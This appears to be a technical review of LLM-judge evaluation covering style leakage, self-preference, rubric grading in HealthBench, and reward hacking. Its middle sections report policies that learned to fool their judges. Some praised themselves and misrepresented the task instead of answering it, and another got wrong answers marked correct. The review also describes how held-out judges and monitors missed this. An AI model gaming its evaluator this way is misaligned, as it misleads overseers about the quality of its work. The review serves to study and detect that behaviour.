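The second and third rows show that a style can pass through an intermediate model. A Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers generated a new dataset, and a fresh Mistral model was trained on that dataset. GPT-4o had written none of the fresh model's training data, yet the leakage was almost as large as when a model was trained directly on GPT-4o's answers. A team that trains on text from an open model may therefore have GPT-4o's style in its data without knowing it.

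The 8.9% leakage score for judges from the same series is the closest match to a policy trained on GPT-4o's answers and judged by GPT-4.1. It is only a rough guide, since half of that measurement comes from Gemini models. The 2.8% score for older judges may be lower partly because they are weaker, as well as more distantly related, since weaker judges give more erratic verdicts, which reduce the leakage score.

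Preference labels caused much less leakage than answers did. In this test, the students first learned from human-written data. Each generator then chose between two answers per prompt, and the students trained on those choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The students had only one round of this training, on a fixed set of answers. A labeller that keeps rating a policy's newest answers has more chances to shape it, and a judge used for reinforcement learning has even more.

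Mixing in other data reduces leakage only in proportion to the amount added. Li, Sun and colleagues replaced some of a generator's 30,000 answers with human-written ones, or with answers from many different models, so that the generator's answers made up 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the data. Leakage rose with the generator's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

### Favour without recognition

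A judge might favour its students, the models trained on its data, because it recognises their answers. To test this, the researchers asked each judge whether an answer came from one of its students. The judges were right 41% to 53% of the time on single answers and 30% to 52% on pairs, about as good as guessing or worse. The researchers then trained BERT, a small, older language model, to identify which of three students wrote each answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

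So the students' outputs carry clear traces of their teachers, even if the judges can't name those teachers. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites similar work by Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), who found that they could often identify a student's teacher from its outputs. Hiding the models' names from the judge doesn't remove these traces.

In another test, Qwen3-8B rewrote the students' answers to change their style, format or wording while keeping their content, and the judges compared them again. For GPT and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after the style rewrite (tone and rhythm), 9.8% after the format rewrite, and 11.2% after the wording rewrite. For Llama and Gemini the drop was smaller, from 18.8% to 14.5% at best. Since more than half the leakage remained after the format rewrite, a control for length and markdown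 would probably leave much of it in the win rate.

Warning the judge against self-preference didn't help either. Error bias compares how often a judge wrongly prefers the related model with how often it wrongly prefers the other one. On human-labelled pairs involving models trained on data from GPT-4, GPT-4's error bias was 17.8 with the ordinary prompt and 18.3 with the warning. Only a correction fitted to separate labelled examples made a large difference, lowering the bias to 7.3.

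### Choosing a judge with no part in the training

A team can look for leakage only if it knows where the training data came from. It should disclose which models wrote the answers and which gave the preference labels, and identify the teachers of any open model it used as a teacher.

With that record, it can choose an evaluation judge unrelated to the policies' data. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models trained to summarise and classify articles, used judges from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral because none shared a family with the teacher or the student. A finding counted only if it held under each judge alone. The judges compared each summary with the original article, because comparing it with the teacher's summary would have rewarded copying the teacher. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) similarly let no model serve as both generator and judge when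 building its benchmark.

If a policy has already been trained on data from the judge's family, the team can rescore its stored answers with other judges, without retraining the policy. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) used one Qwen model as both teacher and judge, then rescored the same responses with seven other judges. But a judge from another developer isn't necessarily independent, because it may also have been trained on the teacher's outputs.

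### A student from another source

Suppose a team trains a policy on GPT-4o's answers and GPT-4.1 prefers it to the untuned version. The training method may have worked, or the policy may have learned to write like an OpenAI model. To distinguish these explanations, the team can train a second policy from the same base model, with the same prompts and method, on answers or labels from another developer's model.

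Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) ran part of this control in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. Their policies repeatedly wrote new answers, an annotator model rated them, and the policies trained on pairs with clearly different ratings. In the main runs, GPT-4o supplied model answers, rated the policies' answers and judged the final win rates. Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, a gain of 13.6 points. With Llama 3.1 70B as the annotator instead, it gained about 8.4 points. Mistral 7B gained 11.7 points with GPT-4o as the annotator and about 9.6 with Mistral Large.

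Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings. The Llama policy may have scored 5.2 points lower because GPT-4o is the better annotator, or because GPT-4o favored a policy shaped by its own preferences. GPT-4o judged both versions, so these scores can't show which explanation is right. Better annotation would be the likelier cause if an unrelated judge also put the GPT-4o version about five points ahead, and GPT-4o's preferences would be if the gap vanished. Each result also comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be chance.

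*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI dental hygiene coach, compares judges using a fixed rule. One check tests whether a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude's data. It flags a bias only if the Claude judge differs from a control judge in the expected direction and the 95% interval excludes zero.

Cost is one reason teams don't train a matched student on another teacher's data. *QUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, calls regenerating its corpus with another teacher prohibitively expensive. It instead varied the judge that gave the training rewards, so the original teacher's style remains in every version of the policy.

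### When GPT-4.1 both labels and judges

*Alignment Tampering* (2026), which studies how preference training can amplify unwanted biases, used GPT-4.1 both to label preferences and to decide win rates. The paper checked both roles against models from other developers. When ranking four answers to a prompt, GPT-4.1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5, so it ordered about three-quarters of the answer pairs the same way they did. In the clearest cases, where GPT-4.1 ranked the biased answer first and the unbiased one last, the other two agreed more than 99% of the time.

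For the win labels, the check used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree. Kappa was 0.77 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.71 between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. These values are high, but they can hide leakage. With two possible verdicts and win rates near 50%, a kappa of 0.77 means that GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagree on about 11.5% of pairs. Their win rates match if the disagreements split evenly, but if GPT-4.1 favours the policy it helped to train in all of them, that policy's win rate might be 55.75% under GPT-4.1 and 44.25% under Gemini, with the same kappa. Reporting the win rate under each judge would show which happened.

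*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) compared results across judges, but only GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, which may share preferences. Its human check is more informative. On 500 pairs, GPT-4o mini and one annotator agreed 88.4% of the time. Their disagreements nearly cancelled out, with the judge giving a positive verdict on 279 pairs and the annotator on 273. This supports GPT-4o mini's overall win rate, but not GPT-4.1's.

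*ActReview* (2026), a paper on generating peer reviews, provides a stronger check with a newer OpenAI model. It used GPT-5.4 to improve the training data, write rubrics, score rewards and judge the results. Claude, which had no part in the training, and human annotators then evaluated the same outputs on 200 instances. GPT-5.4, Claude and the annotators all preferred the trained policy to each of three rivals, by similar margins, so GPT-5.4's preferences alone are unlikely to explain the wins. But with 200 instances, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so leakage could still account for several points of GPT-5.4's win rates.

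## Policies that learned to please a judge

A policy fine-tuned on another model's answers can pick up the preferences of that model's family as a side effect. Reinforcement learning with an LLM judge directly trains the policy to score well with the judge. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the policy can learn to produce it. This is called reward hacking when the score rises without any improvement in what the score is meant to measure.

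Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, fine-tuned two policies from Llama 3.1 8B that exploited LLM judges. GPT-4.1 scored one of them about as high as o3.

### A stand-in for true quality

Reward hacking is hard to see in open-ended tasks because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained policies on the scores of a weaker "proxy" model and tracked both scores. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point (a measure of how much its answers had changed), then declined.

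Liu and colleagues copied this design with LLM judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to reproduce its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their thinking first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

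The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each policy wrote eight answers per prompt, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compared each answer's score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Training made answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Meanwhile, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 separate prompts, but its scores were not used for training.

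### Hacking that the gold judge caught, and hacking that it missed

The policies trained with non-reasoning judges behaved as Gao, Schulman and Hilton would have predicted. Most eventually got the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Penalizing policies for moving too far from the original policy didn't help at any of the four strengths tested.

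The policies trained with reasoning judges also got nearly perfect scores from those judges, but this time gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising too, which by the usual test meant the policies had improved.

Liu and colleagues then read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The answers misrepresented the user's request and praised themselves instead of doing the task. The judge prompt already included a warning against answers designed to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

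A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict which kind of hacking it led to. The table gives each training judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
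| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning, not trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Unlike the others, the last two judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. They may have copied its blind spots too, in which case an exploit that worked on them would also work on gpt-oss-120b.

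Agreement on a fixed test set is a poor guide to whether policies will exploit a judge, because training reinforces the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly gives top marks to one answer in 1,000. A test on 738 answers would probably contain one such error or none, so the judge would look accurate. But a training step that samples 8,000 answers would contain about eight of these errors and reward them all, making them more common in the next step. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) also found that a judge's accuracy didn't predict whether policies would exploit it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the paper's 36 main runs, and only on hard prompts.

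### The scores from GPT-4.1

Liu and colleagues next tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard v2.0, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They also tested a second Llama policy, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. In the table, "adjusted" means with style control.

| Policy | Creative writing, adjusted | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, adjusted | Hard prompts, raw |
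|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise training judge | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise training judge | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2 | 22.8 | 27.4 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 8.7 |

After the adjustment, the confidence intervals of the pairwise policy and o3 overlap on both sets. The pointwise policy scores 39.1 on hard prompts, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 27.4 and almost five times the score of Nemotron, a fine-tuned Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters. The results table has no score for Llama 3.1 8B before this training, so the exact gain is unknown.

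The evidence that the answers did not do the tasks comes from the 100 answers by the pointwise policy. The one full example that Liu and colleagues print from the pairwise policy attempts the task and also tries to manipulate the judge, so some of that policy's wins may reflect real work. Liu and colleagues report no human verdicts on the Arena-Hard answers, so we can't tell how many of each policy's points came from manipulation.

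Earlier versions of these benchmarks had a similar weakness. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported that a constant, irrelevant answer designed to cheat could get top-ranked scores on the first Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The Llama policies learned their answers through ordinary training on a judge's scores, without anyone designing them, and the training prompts came from a different source than Arena-Hard's.

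### Why a second judge didn't help

Teams often guard against reward hacking by tracking a held-out judge, one that plays no part in training, and watching for its scores to diverge from the training judge's. As in the earlier example with an OpenAI judge and an Anthropic judge, the true quality of the answers cancels when we subtract one judge's score from the other's. If $J(t)$ is a judge's score at training step $t$ and $b(t)$ its bias towards the answers, then

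$$J_{\text{train}}(t) - J_{\text{held-out}}(t) = b_{\text{train}}(t) - b_{\text{held-out}}(t).$$

If both judges' biases are constant, the gap is constant too, so a widening gap means that at least one judge's bias is changing as the policy changes.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini to give the rewards and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a held-out judge. Scores from both judges rose at first. Around step 240, scores from Claude peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while those from GPT-4o mini kept climbing to 72%. Without the held-out judge, a team would have kept training a policy that was getting worse. Randomly leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at each step reduced the decline but didn't stop it.

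But a steady gap doesn't prove that a policy is improving. If an exploit works equally well on both judges, their biases grow together and the gap stays the same. This is probably what happened with gpt-oss-120b and the reasoning judges trained to imitate it. Yang, Guo and colleagues also note that their check can't rule out the possibility that the held-out judge's errors change with the policy.

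GPT-4.1 was also a held-out judge, from a different model family than the Qwen3 judges that gave the rewards. But it was not fully independent of them, because they had learned from gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI made both that model and GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues report no Arena-Hard scores from a judge made by another developer, so we don't know whether Claude or Gemini would also have overrated the policies.

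Even judges from several developers can miss a decline if they all apply the same incomplete criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked their policies with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel detected the hacking when GPT-4o mini was the training judge. On medical prompts, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the panel's scores rose along with the training scores. But when strong judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

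### Format and style control

The pointwise policy also faced a new task format, since it was trained on scores given to single answers and Arena-Hard compares two. Its high score in creative writing shows that the exploit could survive this change. It did much worse on hard prompts, perhaps because GPT-4.1 first writes its own answer on that set, which makes a missing answer easier to detect. The pairwise policy still scored 86.2 there. It had trained on pairwise comparisons, but also with a larger judge, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

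Style control removed about half of the pairwise policy's advantage over the baseline on hard prompts, measured in log-odds. The policy's score fell from 97.2% to 86.2%, which lowers the log-odds advantage from about 3.5 to about 1.8 if we treat the scores as ordinary win rates. Style control could not remove the effect that statements in the answers had on the judge.

The correction also made the result look more believable. A raw score of 97.2, more than 16 points above o3's, should make anyone suspicious of an 8-billion-parameter policy, but an adjusted score just below o3's seems impressive and still possible. Teams should report both scores and look closely at any policy whose score changes greatly when they control for style.

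### How far the result extends

Only the Llama policies showed the full effect. The policies trained from Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B didn't perform as well, and Liu and colleagues suggested that the base models explained the difference. With the same amount of training, one policy may find an exploit that another doesn't.

The training was also unusually heavy, running for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours on dozens of GPUs. The gold judge's scores rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster, which suggests the policies had found the exploit by then. A team that trains for 200 steps, or fine-tunes once on a fixed dataset, optimizes much less against a judge. The experiment shows that a high win rate from GPT-4.1 can be nearly worthless, but not how often this happens in practice.

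Milder hacking can also go undetected on an LLM-judged benchmark. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and trained Qwen3 4B on its scores. In one experiment, the judge gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. The resulting policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the 8.5 of a policy trained without the bonus. But it scored only 23.7 against 33.3 on IFBench, a program-checkable test of instruction following, a large loss of ability that Arena-Hard did not show. In a similar experiment on medical prompts, Arena-Hard did show a loss, with the self-praising policy scoring 8.5 and the policy trained without the bonus scoring 10.6.

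### A sudden jump on SimpleQA

Factual answers are also at risk, even when the judge is given the correct answer. Su (2026) describes such a case in *When the Judge Gets Played*. Su trained four models on four mixtures of tasks, for a total of 16 runs. For factual questions, GPT-4o graded each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. GPT-4o also judged the final evaluations, so this setup had no independent judge.

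In one run, Qwen3 4B, trained only on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, stayed near its starting level for about 400 steps. Then its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had not trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. The other 15 runs showed nothing similar.

Su took a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions and checked whether each answer contained the reference answer or its main words.

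| Policy | Judged correct | Contained the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 4B trained only on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4o marked about 47 (31.3%) of the trained policy's 150 answers correct, and 85% of those did not contain the reference answer. Su's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the answers marked correct, but the table shows it is a share of all answers. The 31.3% comes from the end of training, and Su calls it the cleaner figure but doesn't explain why it is so far below the 95% peak.

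Repeated judging can show that a judge is inconsistent, but it didn't expose this problem because GPT-4o was consistently wrong. When it judged the same SimpleQA answers five more times, its scores stayed between 32% and 34%.

The trained policy had begun writing longer answers with headings, bullet points and invented background sections. To test whether this format influenced the judge, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several policies without changing their content. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This fits Soumik's finding that GPT-4o favoured markdown on factual questions. However, GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers while reformatting them, and Su doesn't report a reference check on the new versions.

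Su argues that the trained policy already used the format GPT-4o most preferred, so reformatting could not raise its score. Most of the results support this. When a second OpenAI model did the reformatting, the trained policy's score fell slightly, from 31.3% to 30.0%, while the untrained model's rose to 20.0%. But when GPT-4o did the reformatting, the trained policy gained 10 points on SimpleQA, almost as much as the others, so its format could still be improved.

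Su then replaced the long judge prompt with a much shorter one and saw no more hacking in many further runs. The new prompt may be harder to exploit, but these runs are weak evidence of that, because hacking had appeared in only one of the first 16.

### What did expose the problem

People found both exploits by reading the answers, and a small sample would have been enough. In Su's run, about 27% of all answers were marked correct without containing the reference. A reader who checked ten random answers against the references would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one such answer. Checking two of the answers marked correct would have given a 98% chance. Reading the winning answers is therefore more efficient, especially those where a weak policy beats a strong baseline.

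Rare exploits take larger samples to find. If a share $f$ of answers exploits the judge, the chance that $n$ random answers include none of them is $(1-f)^n$. Someone who reads 30 answers has a 4% chance of missing an exploit that appears in 10% of answers, and a 74% chance of missing one that appears in 1%, though a rarer exploit also changes the win rate less.

Where short reference answers exist, a script can easily match every answer against them. Matching can reject a correct paraphrase or accept a wrong answer that mentions the right name. In Su's table, more of the untrained model's answers contained the reference than GPT-4o marked correct, but a disagreement of a few points is much smaller than a gap of 25. Creative writing has no reference to match, so somebody has to read the text.

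A sudden rise in a training curve can help a team decide when to check for hacking. In five of the six runs where Wang and colleagues' policies hacked the judge, the exploit spread rapidly within 100 steps of its first clear appearance. But a sudden rise doesn't prove hacking, and gradual hacking may produce no jump, so teams should save answers throughout training and compare early ones with late ones. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that makes this comparison. Without access to the unbiased scores, its best version located the start of the hacking to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

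A stricter judge may also help. *OPD Before RL* (2026) deals with policies that raise their scores by claiming to be correct. When a judge regraded the answers with instructions to ignore unsupported claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion, the scores fell. Asking for evidence may work better than the warnings that failed with gpt-oss-120b, but the two studies used different judges and policies. A team that asks for evidence should still read some of the answers that keep their high scores.

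## Rubrics and physicians: GPT-4.1 as grader in HealthBench

When a judge model picks the better of two answers, its preferences determine how much accuracy, completeness and tone count. In rubric grading, people set these weights in advance by writing a list of criteria for each prompt and assigning points to each one. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a script adds up the points. The judge grades each policy's answers separately, so their order can't influence it, and researchers compare average scores instead of counting wins.

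HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 with GPT-4.1 as the grader, applies this method to medicine. Each of its 5,000 conversations ends with a user message that the policy must answer. Physicians wrote the criteria, which are worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for mistakes and dangerous advice. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used much of the benchmark to grade Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The median question had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described things to avoid.

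GPT-4.1 grades one criterion at a time. It receives the conversation, the policy's answer and the criterion, and returns a verdict with a short explanation. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of part of HealthBench, give the formula for the score of one answer:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k m_k\,p_k}{\sum_{k:\,p_k>0} p_k}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator sums only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1. A policy's overall score is the average over all conversations, set to 0 if negative.

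Suppose a user asks what to do about a missed dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Agnoli and colleagues quote the last criterion below from HealthBench, and the others are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take the missed dose if it is still the same day | +7 | Met | Met |
| Says to call the clinic if in doubt | +5 | Met | Met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +4 | Not met | Met |
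| Asks when the dose was due | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a double dose after missing a dose | −8 | Not met | Met |

Answer A earns 12 of 20 points, or 60%. Answer B earns all 20 and loses 8, so it also scores 60%, even though it gives dangerous advice. If the grader overlooks the double dose, B's score rises to 100%. In some benchmarks, points earned elsewhere can't offset a dangerous error. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), for example, gives an answer zero if it contains any safety-critical error.

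### How well GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians

OpenAI published a set of physician verdicts for testing graders. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Most cases have verdicts from two physicians. The set covers 34 "consensus" criteria, which are general enough to apply to many conversations.

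Physicians marked 77% of these criteria as met, so a grader that always says "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Macro F1 corrects for this by giving both verdicts equal weight. For each verdict,

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{g+h},$$

where $g$ is how often the grader gave that verdict, $h$ is how often the physicians gave it, and $c$ is how often both gave it on the same case. Macro F1 is the average of the values for "met" and "not met". The grader that always says "met" gets 0.87 for the first and 0 for the second, a macro F1 of only 0.44.

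GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 in OpenAI's test. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 of the cases, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, while physicians compared with one another scored 0.681. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician slightly more often than another physician does.

If a physician marks 77 of 100 criteria as met and 23 as not met, for example, a grader that agrees on 66 of the 77 and 13 of the 23 has a macro F1 of 0.71. It matches the physician on 79% of the criteria but wrongly passes 10 of the 23 that the answer failed.

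*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) notes that GPT-4.1 was the best grader in OpenAI's original work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) later tested five other models on the physician verdicts.

| Grader | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 |
| Physicians, compared with one another | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.64 |
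| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 |

GPT-5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4.1, but it agreed with physicians less. The comparison is approximate because OpenAI's grading prompt includes each criterion's point value and the prompt used by Pombal and colleagues doesn't.

Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this limits how high any grader can score. We can estimate the limit by assuming that exactly two physicians reviewed each case. A grader that matched them whenever they agreed would then score between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it handled the split cases. Under the same assumption, physicians compared with one another would score 0.68, which is what Agnoli and colleagues measured. Matching the average physician's score is therefore easier than matching physicians whenever they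 agree. GPT-4.1 scores well below 0.80, so it must sometimes contradict both physicians.

Differences in how harshly individual physicians graded explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

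### What the physician test leaves open

The test pools verdicts on many answers, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1's errors favour one policy over another. Suppose policies A and B each meet half of 1,000 equally weighted criteria, and a grader gets 20% of its verdicts wrong on each policy. If the errors fall evenly in both directions, each policy scores 50%. If every error on A's answers is a wrong pass and every error on B's is a wrong fail, A scores 70% and B scores 30%. The pooled macro F1 is 0.80 in both cases. To compare two policies, a team needs the grader's rates of wrong passes and wrong fails for each policy.

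The test also leaves out most of the criteria that determine a HealthBench score. Of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues graded, 85% were each written for a single conversation, and the physician verdicts cover only the criteria shared across conversations. A specific criterion, such as one that names a drug and a dose, may be easier to grade than a general one about clear communication, but it may also depend on medical details that GPT-4.1 gets wrong.

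Even perfect grading would miss errors that no criterion describes. If an answer invents a drug interaction and the physicians didn't think of that mistake, the answer loses no points. *When Rubrics Fail* studies this problem by inserting errors into medical answers before grading them.

### Self-preference with a rubric

GPT-4.1 graded its own answers at HealthBench's launch. The Decoder, in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, reported that newer models had reduced worst-case errors and singled out GPT-4.1. The physician test doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 graded its own answers as strictly as other models'.

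Pombal and colleagues tested twelve other judges for this kind of self-preference. They started with two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion: IFEval, which tests instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which tests code. For each judge, they measured how often it passed criteria that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

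On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically reliable for only two. The ratios on LiveCodeBench were much larger for some judges, reaching 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of all criteria correctly, so its ratio compares rare errors. Its failures may also be subtler than weaker models' failures and so harder to spot. When the researchers compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the fourth.

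HealthBench has no program to check the answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. They calculated how far each judge's score for a model was from the reference score, then subtracted the judge's average deviation to remove general strictness. These are some of the results, in points out of 100:

| Judge | GPT-5's answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5's | Llama 4 Maverick's | Gemma 3 4B's |
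|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | +2.0 | +2.5 | −2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +1.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −3.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +3.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −12.5 | −6.9 | +0.5 | +10.9 |

The difference between two cells in a row shows how much a judge distorts the comparison of two policies. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-5 gains 2.6 points relative to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.7 relative to Gemma 3 4B.

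Gemma 3 4B's 10.9-point bonus for itself is the largest in the study, but not all of it is self-preference. Six other judges overrated the same answers by 3 to 5 points. Gemma is also a weak judge, and a judge that makes many errors in both directions tends to give weak models too much credit and strong models too little. GPT-5's bonus is harder to explain this way. But the reference is a vote by language models, and if they underrated GPT-5's answers, some of its 4.6 points would be deserved.

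When gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, failed a criterion, GPT-5 wrongly marked it as passed 37% more often than for unrelated models. Yet GPT-5 scored gpt-oss-120b 1.5 points too low overall. Both results are possible because the overall score also reflects errors against a model.

Rubrics reduced self-preference compared with asking which answer is better. On IFEval, nine open-weight judges favoured their own answers much more in pairwise comparisons than when they marked answers against criteria. But giving each answer a single score reduced self-preference about as much as a rubric did, so some of the benefit may come from judging answers separately.

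On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger on negative criteria and on criteria about communication or emergency referrals, and weaker on criteria about following instructions. The prompt may partly explain the result for negative criteria, because judges that aren't shown the points have to infer from the wording that a criterion describes something bad.

A majority vote among several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, partly because the judges sometimes made the same mistakes. On LiveCodeBench, a panel of five reduced the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20 to 4.

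### Eight judges rank medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* used a much looser rubric. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians and then judged the answers. For each question, a judge saw all eight answers without the models' names. It scored each from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked them by its overall clinical judgment.

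The main measure compares ranks for the same answer, much like the column test for family preference:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \ne j} r_{kj} - r_{jj},$$

where $r_{kj}$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, and 1 is the best rank. If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, $D_j$ is 2.

| Judge | Places higher than the other judges ranked the same answers |
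|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 |
| Average | 1.22 |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, the two OpenAI judges most strongly. As in the column test, comparing biased judges with one another slightly overstates the bias. If all eight were equally biased, the shift relative to a neutral judge would be about 1.07 places.

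The researchers then removed the rubric and asked the judges to rank answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality. The average bias was 1.26 places, and seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, whose bias of 0.16 places could be due to chance. Rankings with and without the rubric put 91.5% of answer pairs in the same order.

The researchers conclude that rubric design does not effectively control self-preference, but their experiment doesn't support such a broad claim because their rubric left most of the decision to the judge. A model asked how accurate an answer is will probably agree with one that reflects its own medical beliefs, even when they are wrong. A HealthBench criterion such as "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" instead specifies which fact to look for. The judges in the experiment could also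 ignore their rubric scores when they ranked the answers.

Physician review of these answers is incomplete, so we don't know whether the models overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them. GPT-4.1 was not among the judges.

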